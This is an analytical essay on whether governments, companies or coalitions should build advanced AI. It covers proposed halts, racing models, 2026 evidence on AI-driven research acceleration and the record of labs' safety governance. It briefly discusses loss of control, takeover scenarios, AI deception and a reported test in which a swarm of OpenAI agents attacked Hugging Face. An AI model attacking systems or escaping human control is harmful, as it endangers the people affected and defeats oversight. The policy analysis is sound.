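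They do see some differences between builders. If a government really needed a developer's advice, they would recommend Demis Hassabis, the only leader they have found who consistently keeps his word. They call this recommendation low-confidence and purely relative. They also think a builder's honesty helps little if the builder doesn't know how to make the system safe.

The physicist Max Tegmark makes a similar argument against allies racing together to build AI. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he criticizes what Dario Amodei calls the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, and win over other countries with a mix of military superiority and shared benefits. Belfield's allied partnership has much in common with this plan.

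Tegmark calls the race to build AGI a "suicide race" because, if nobody can control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He expects China to respond to the coalition by racing too, and both sides to cut corners on safety.

His argument doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, only on developers learning to build it before anyone learns to control it. He thinks this is likely because companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, which is different from training them not to have harmful goals. The first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory and other software, and he considers research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive.

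Tegmark made that judgement in 2024, and some forecasters still share it. Writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) said in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that researchers were more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help.

In his 2025 post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, Aaronson doubts that an AI's goals are as independent of its abilities as they believe. He also suspects that practical bottlenecks would slow the takeover they describe. But he thinks a reader who accepts only a quarter of the book should still want governments to be more cautious.

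A reader commenting on Tegmark's essay points to another assumption, that losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thought permanent dictatorship was several times more likely could accept much of what Tegmark says about alignment and still want the democracies to race.

### How much the difficulty of alignment matters

Some invented figures illustrate how much the case for a halt depends on how hard alignment is. They give the chance of losing control of a superintelligence built by a careless or a careful developer.

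| Difficulty of alignment | Careless builder | Careful builder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach for now | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Hard, but possible with time | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| Ordinary engineering | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

If no one can align advanced AI, choosing the careful builder still lowers the risk by five points. That reduction would be well worth having if nothing better were available, so even someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares has a reason to care who builds it.

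A halt might do much more to reduce the danger, even if it were likely to fail. Suppose a halt removes the danger if it holds and leaves the careless builder in charge if it breaks down. If alignment is out of reach, the halt would need slightly more than a 5% chance of holding to be safer than the careful builder. If alignment is merely hard, it would need more than a 60% chance. People can therefore agree about how likely a treaty is to work and still disagree about whether to rely entirely on one.

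If alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, neither halting AI development nor having a cautious builder makes much difference to the danger of misalignment. Concentration of power and misuse would then be better reasons for choosing one builder over another.

### Who would enforce a halt?

To enforce a halt on advanced AI, somebody would have to find the data centres, count the chips and punish whoever broke the rules. Companies can't do this to one another, let alone to a foreign state. Anyone who wants a halt must therefore trust governments with considerable power, and must still choose between national and international enforcement.

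One possible answer is that policing a ban is easier than running a project. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest something like this when they list the experts governments would need: people who make AI chips, build data centres and monitor whether foreign powers comply. Experts in training more capable models would get no veto. The enforcers would not have to agree on a design, divide the profits or choose a model's values. They would also have no new weights for spies to steal and no superintelligence for corrupt inspectors to abuse.

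A ban would be simpler to carry out than a joint project, which can begin with a few willing states, but it needs wider agreement because it fails if one capable state stays out. States would also have to accept punishment for violating the ban. The Soviet Union's refusal to accept such a term was one of its objections to the Baruch Plan.

To avoid needing a treaty first, Tegmark would have each country set safety standards for its own developers, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could freely sell "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Before releasing an AGI, a developer would have to show with numbers that the risk was acceptably low. He cites the standards for jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001% an hour, and for nuclear reactors, whose risk of meltdown is below 0.0001% a year. For potentially uncontrollable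 AGI, the rules would cover development as well as release.

The United States and China would adopt these standards out of self-interest, and would then have a reason to press the rest of the world to follow. Neither would have to trust the other at the start, which is an advantage over a treaty. But each government would have to conclude separately that its own developers could not control AGI. A government that believed its developers could control AGI would see its self-interest differently. Tegmark also leaves open who should build AGI once somebody can meet the standards, so he mostly postpones the choice of builder rather than dismissing it.

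Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that America is serious, and then to make a determined attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

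That fallback makes the choice of builder important again, because the builder would have to go slowly on purpose while watching a rival. Amodei, whom Lifland was answering, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Some politicians disagree. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

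### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think plans like these would make matters worse. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

Their argument about speed concerns the use of AI more than its invention. Even if developers improve their models very quickly, businesses still have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, until owners redesigned them around production lines. Mistakes also make people cautious. One tool for predicting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, looked accurate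 in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, by limiting what each system can access, auditing and monitoring it, and fitting automatic shut-offs. This approach doesn't assume that anyone will solve alignment perfectly. People who fear superintelligence usually expect AI to become extremely powerful and try to give it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They regard deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem, but expect better AI to help detect it.

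On this view, many organisations should build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour competition, the open release of models and several regulators instead of one. They usually want the businesses and people who use AI to have more control over it, and governments and developers to have less. A national monopoly would conflict with all of these preferences, and so would a consortium with a worldwide ban. By the same reasoning, a market with three or four developers is too concentrated.

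In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI, arguing that such limits create a single point of failure. If thousands of services depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the weights leak, a country that relied on secrecy has little else to protect it. They prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. To guard against biological attacks, for example, suppliers could screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

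The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs but not of safety. He argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's unpredictable new abilities justified extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they wrote that an intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm occurs, if it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

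The proposals for government control differ widely on these criteria. The bill from Sanders and Casar would apply before any harm occurred and restrict developers as well as criminals, but Congress would have to pass it. A president's use of the Defense Production Act to direct the country's AI chips to a secret project would meet all three. Narayanan and Kapoor regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild intervention.

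They also doubt that limits on access would last. Nuclear controls depend on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, and they see no equivalent physical bottleneck for AI. This conflicts with Belfield's evidence about how few companies can make advanced chips. Scarce chips can restrict who trains the next frontier model, but they do much less to stop people from using a model whose weights are already public. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing development than at preventing misuse.

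The normal-technology case has two important gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their original analysis, so they don't answer Aschenbrenner's claim that a government needs superintelligence to avoid defeat. They also admit that resilience requires patient work by many agencies, which the American government is bad at.

If they are wrong about speed or control, having many builders becomes a weakness. Each additional developer might lose control of its system, and nobody could recall a dangerous model after its open release. They acknowledge that competition and open models might make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

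### The evidence of 2026

The main challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's view is AI's growing role in AI research. The fear is that this will lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. In 2025 they thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely than a sudden leap.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (recounted in Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron*, 2026). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to the Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution.

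The finding is significant but hard to check. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before its stock-market listing and redacted the most useful evidence. METR said that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but sceptics replied that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

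In October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues reported in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed AI system set its own research agenda or designed its own successor. But they found that AI systems doing research inside the companies had access to the companies' most sensitive code, data and models. This counts against the argument that organisations will keep AI away from consequential work until it has proved reliable, since developers may trust AI more readily than hospitals do.

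Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its AI research Claude was doing. In a September 2026 note, several weeks before METR's report, Narayanan denied that the chart showed an intelligence explosion was close. He wrote that a year earlier, people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams had since reached that point, but they still needed people and were releasing software only moderately faster. He expected the same in research, because people would still have to do the work that nobody can specify as a task. His team had found that AI agents lacked judgement in open-ended research, but he didn't base his argument on this, because developers might soon fix it.

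The distinction between doing tasks and making progress also applies to METR's result, because METR measured well-specified tasks. But Narayanan conceded that people could lose control under "full RSI", a closed loop in which AI improves AI without enough human oversight. He wrote that this was a better target for regulation than computing power. Ball, who worries about overbroad rules, also supports laws to keep people in control of how AI develops its successors. Amodei's proposals that November included a speed limit to prevent full RSI, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

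Such a rule is much narrower than a halt, but it would still restrict developers before any harm occurred. It would also apply to work inside the laboratory, which screening and better cybersecurity elsewhere cannot control. Inspectors would have to see how a developer conducts its research. A government can compel a private company to let them in, but in a secret government project, the officials who wanted faster progress might also decide what the inspectors could see.

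## Whether competition makes the builders careless

Critics of companies building advanced AI fear that they will cut back on safety to keep up with each other, and even the heads of the leading companies now say that competition makes AI more dangerous. People who want companies to keep building AI reply that markets also reward care, and that a government racing another government would have at least as much reason to hurry.

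### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known mathematical account of such a race, describes several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

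A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the best team leads the second by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still finishing first. The second team could overtake it by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets 1 − e when that happens. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when

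s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if Δ/e is greater than 1.

In one example, the leader is ahead by 0.2, which is a fifth of what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, more than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

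In this example the second team never wins. The leader takes risks only because of what the second team might do.

### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk before anyone knows how big the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The higher μ is, the more skill counts compared with recklessness. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

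| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. At μ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the danger is slightly lower with five teams (4.0%) than with two (4.7%).

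The less obvious result is that information makes the race more dangerous. A team that has no idea where it stands gains little from a small cut in safety, because the cut probably won't change who wins. If it can see a rival close behind, it has a strong reason to cut safety. The race is always safest when the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

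This seems to count against the many proposals for developers to share more about their progress with one another. But the teams in the model choose only once and cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Knowing about rivals' progress may therefore be harmful when developers have no way to agree, but necessary once they have an agreement.

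Racing can also reduce safety without anyone deciding to cut corners. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by Carlsmith in which a developer is safe as long as its systems are no more capable than its safety methods can handle. When developers hurry, researchers have less time to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives, so they know less at every stage.

### The race to the top

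The racing model leaves out regulators, courts, customers who avoid unsafe products, and safety methods that spread from one company to another. Two small additions to the model, neither in the original paper, suggest how much these factors could matter.

The first addition is legal liability, which makes a winner whose AI causes a disaster also pay a penalty, L. The second team then has more to lose by overtaking carelessly, and the leader's level of safety rises to (L + Δ(1 + L))/(L + e). The second addition is a published safety method that halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety. This doubles the leader's safety from Δ/e to 2Δ/e, up to the limit of 1.

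| Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 80% |
| Penalty worth half the prize | 20% | 47% |
| Safety costs half as much speed | 20% | 60% |

Both make a large difference even though the teams are as selfish as before. But the penalty works only if somebody can collect it. A company can't pay more than it owns, and a bad enough disaster would leave no court to hear the case.

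*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". He thinks one careful company can make its rivals more careful. It can publish its safety techniques for others to use. It can attract talented people who want to work somewhere responsible, so rivals have to match its practices to compete for staff. It can also explain the risks in enough detail for the public to supervise the industry better.

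His best example is recruitment. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

This is plausible, but it is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The mechanism also probably works best for precautions that are visible and easy to adopt. A candidate can easily reward a company for publishing research, but may never learn that it tested a model for three more months.

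Amodei admits that the strategy involves a tension, because a company has more influence on its rivals when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

Aviation provides evidence for both sides. In Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Nick Reese, a former American technology official, says that people judge airlines by punctuality and the absence of crashes, but tolerate serious failures in AI. Airlines compete hard and still fly safely, partly because crashes are public and regulators can ground a type of aircraft. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes how Boeing hid the limitations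 of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. Competition led to that failure even though aviation has far stricter rules than AI.

Companies can also reduce enmity itself. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A company that kept this promise would feel almost no enmity towards a careful rival, though OpenAI has so far kept competing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the racing model to study what happens if developers commit to giving away much of any enormous profit, which would make winning less important.

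Shared ownership may also reduce the pressure to race. Google owns DeepMind and part of Anthropic, so it would profit if Anthropic built AGI safely first. But it would profit much more if DeepMind did, and the researchers and founders who set the pace may care more about winning than Google's shareholders do.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the capabilities of its models to the safeguards they need. The company removed a pledge to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

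Anthropic repeated the argument in June. It conceded that one company could pause more easily than several, but said that pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It would support a pause on the condition that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026).

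The revised policy is close to what the racing model predicts, because it makes Anthropic's caution depend on its lead. It is also a setback for the race to the top. Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a company could keep strict promises and still succeed, but their rivals' behaviour gave them a reason to weaken one.

Anthropic may still slow down alone. In November it postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else to do the same. This also fits the model of competition, since by then many observers thought Anthropic was ahead. The promise it gave up in February was to stop even when it was not ahead.

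### The calls to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it deliberately.

More than 1,200 people signed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signatories did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred planning ahead to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines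 wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies feel the pressure, including some with the power to set priorities. It is weaker evidence that they can't resist it, because competition gives them an excuse for their haste as well as an explanation.

On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called on the industry to slow down. He had thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because AI was doing more of the work of AI research, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

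He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

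The first step, admitting evaluators, is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Evaluators may discover that a company is going too fast, but admitting them reduces its lead much less than slowing down would.

Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest American developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and connected it to his own proposal for an industry standards body, which could eventually coordinate a slowdown. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They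 Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

### Why no joint slowdown followed

Competition law makes the second step risky. It restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and a court might treat an agreement to delay better models as one of these. A contributor to Lawfare argues that this uncertainty already discourages companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is worst for a coordinated pause. Amodei's plan includes a waiver, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. In November lawyers were still advising the companies on how to limit their antitrust risk, judging by the title of *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

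Some critics think this is a case for applying the law. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies could afford the new rules but newcomers could not. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which could make Accenture reluctant to offend Anthropic.

The first complaint is less persuasive against the legislation Amodei later outlined, which would cover only companies with models at or near the frontier. Most newcomers would be exempt, at least until they caught up.

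In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) agrees that a race for market share and investors' money is likely to end badly. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the head of the company that was winning the race. OpenAI had made a similar point in June, saying that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

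Governments were less willing than the companies to slow AI development. Trump rejected the idea. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in late September, provides for outside auditors but doesn't set a common pace of development.

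On 30 November, Anthropic announced its training delay and an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. The same day, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI should surpass people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and said that its own pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost". People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI argued common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind.

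The two companies had each slowed down for a time, but neither announced an agreement with the other. Parallel restraint like this can end as soon as one company decides it has fallen too far behind.

Anthropic's proposals give a rough idea of how much competition limits a company's caution. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary of his essay. The wait Anthropic is trying on its own is a sixth to a quarter as long. Amodei calls it a first step, and a short trial may be sensible for other reasons, but the difference is what one would expect from a company that wants to be careful but can't be much more careful than its rivals without falling behind.

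### Would a government project end the race?

Merging the American developers into one project would leave China as the nearest rival. In the racing model, how careful the builders are depends on the size of the lead relative to enmity, and a merger could increase both.

A national project could raise or lower the chance of disaster, as some invented figures show. Suppose the leading American company is 0.05 ahead of the next one, with an enmity of 0.25. It chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. A national project that led China by 0.4, with an enmity of 1, would choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance would fall to 60%. But if it led by only 0.1, the chance would rise to 90%. A national project is therefore more attractive to people who believe China is far behind, although they have less reason to fear a Chinese victory.

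The earlier table supports the same conclusion for evenly matched teams. Replacing five companies with an enmity of 0.5 with two states with an enmity of 1 reduces the risk only from 45% to 42% if every team knows the others' capabilities.

Enmity is probably higher between states than between companies. A government that loses may fear for the country's independence, while an American company that loses to another American company can still sell products, and its researchers can change jobs. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials who thought falling behind was unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

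The companies also have this motive. Amodei's first reason for opposing a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The current system therefore combines a commercial race with part of the race between states, and a government project would remove only the commercial race.

A secret government project would also lack some of the forces that make companies careful. It would have no customers to lose and would not need to impress job candidates with its openness. People can generally sue the American government only where it has agreed to let them, so liability would restrain the project less than it restrains a company. Some reasons to hurry would remain even if a project had no rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the wish to beat competitors from two other causes of haste, which are impatience for the benefits and the fact that much of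 the harm from a disaster falls on other people. Both causes apply to an official who wants results before the next election.

However, two governments might reach an agreement more easily than half a dozen companies and their governments would. The New Indian Express summarises a two-player model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that identifies four possible situations: both sides pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the other side rushes to catch up. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible.

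Amodei's plan seems to assume that China would sprint, since he wants tighter controls on chip exports while American companies slow down. The older racing model also supports widening the lead. But in the Leuven model, the side that is behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. That would make sharing evidence of accidents with China at least as important as denying it chips.

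Barnett and Scher leave open how hard an American national project would race, but think this would largely determine whether its staff could notice and deal with danger. It would also be hard to check whether China was slowing down. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground. From the outside, a data centre training a better AI looks much like one answering customers' questions. Two governments that wanted to slow down together would have to let each other's inspectors inside, or find some other way to tell the difference.

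## How the companies' safety commitments have held up

The case for leaving AI to companies depends on safety-minded researchers being able to hold back a system even when a larger firm wants to sell it. DeepMind's founders tried to write independence from commercial pressure into their company's legal structure but never succeeded. OpenAI's founders did write it into theirs, but the protection failed the first time the board relied on it.

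### DeepMind's bid for autonomy

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise that it would not use their technology for weapons and that an ethics board would oversee it. Google never published the names of the board's members.

DeepMind's founders wanted firmer protection. They spent several years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, similar to a charity's, because they thought no single corporation should control such a powerful technology. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

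Google had little reason to agree. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. After ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and gave Hassabis the job of building the Gemini models.

DeepMind then became less open. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a particularly steep fall in DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024, and cites reporting that the company may be withholding research for competitive reasons. In February 2025 Google deleted from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

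None of this shows that DeepMind's work became careless. Hassabis still runs the laboratory, now with more researchers under him. But to hold back a model that Google wanted to sell, he would have to persuade the executives who can replace him.

### Five days at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They gave little public explanation beyond saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

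OpenAI's board was in a strong formal position. Its outside members owned no shares in the company, had a legal duty to its mission, and could remove the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision to remove him only minutes before the public did.

Microsoft had influence because it could offer OpenAI's staff jobs. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at Microsoft, and the company made clear that their colleagues could join them. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever signed it three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and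 D'Angelo stayed with two new directors.

The board's last resort was to let the company fall apart, which Toner reportedly told OpenAI's managers could be consistent with the mission. Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made that threat empty, because they would have carried on the same work at a firm with no nonprofit above it. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. Although Microsoft was supposed to look after the commercial side, it had a large part in deciding who would lead the research.

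The employees' motives were mixed. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis threatened the sale. Others were loyal to Altman, or angry that the board would not explain itself.

It is also unclear how far the dispute was about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dispute arose from a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, because directors can't supervise safety if they don't trust what the chief executive tells them. The episode is strong evidence that the board could not enforce its decision, though it only weakly suggests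 that Altman was reckless.

OpenAI next broke a commitment on computing power. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the promised computing power.

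### What the guardians can do now

The October 2025 settlement with the attorneys general gave OpenAI's nonprofit more specific powers. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand extra safeguards or stop the release of a model, even if the model passes the company's own tests. On questions of safety or security, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

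Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the Foundation's board but attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. But at the time of the settlement, every other Foundation director, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the two boards could hardly check each other.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace directors and, according to the Future of Life Institute, must receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. But they have no committee that can stop a particular model. A "failsafe" lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the arrangement, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. The failsafe is meant for use if the trust turns out badly, but shareholders could also use it against trustees who were doing their job.

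No public record shows OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees overruling management. Anthropic's trustees did not publicly object when the company dropped its pledge to pause. Managers may avoid proposing things that the committee or trustees would reject, in which case the arrangements work out of public view. The committee and trustees may also agree with the managers.

A company can also give up its status as a benefit corporation. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the attorney general can sue such a company for straying from its purpose. In August of that year, CNBC reported that xAI had dropped the status more than a year earlier without announcing it.

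### What outsiders make of the companies

The fullest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies returned. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. A company's overall score is the average of its scores in the six areas, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

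| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

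"Existential safety" covers a company's preparations for controlling systems at least as capable as people. It is the area closest to the dangers that led the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to start their companies, and the highest grade any of the three earned in it was a D+.

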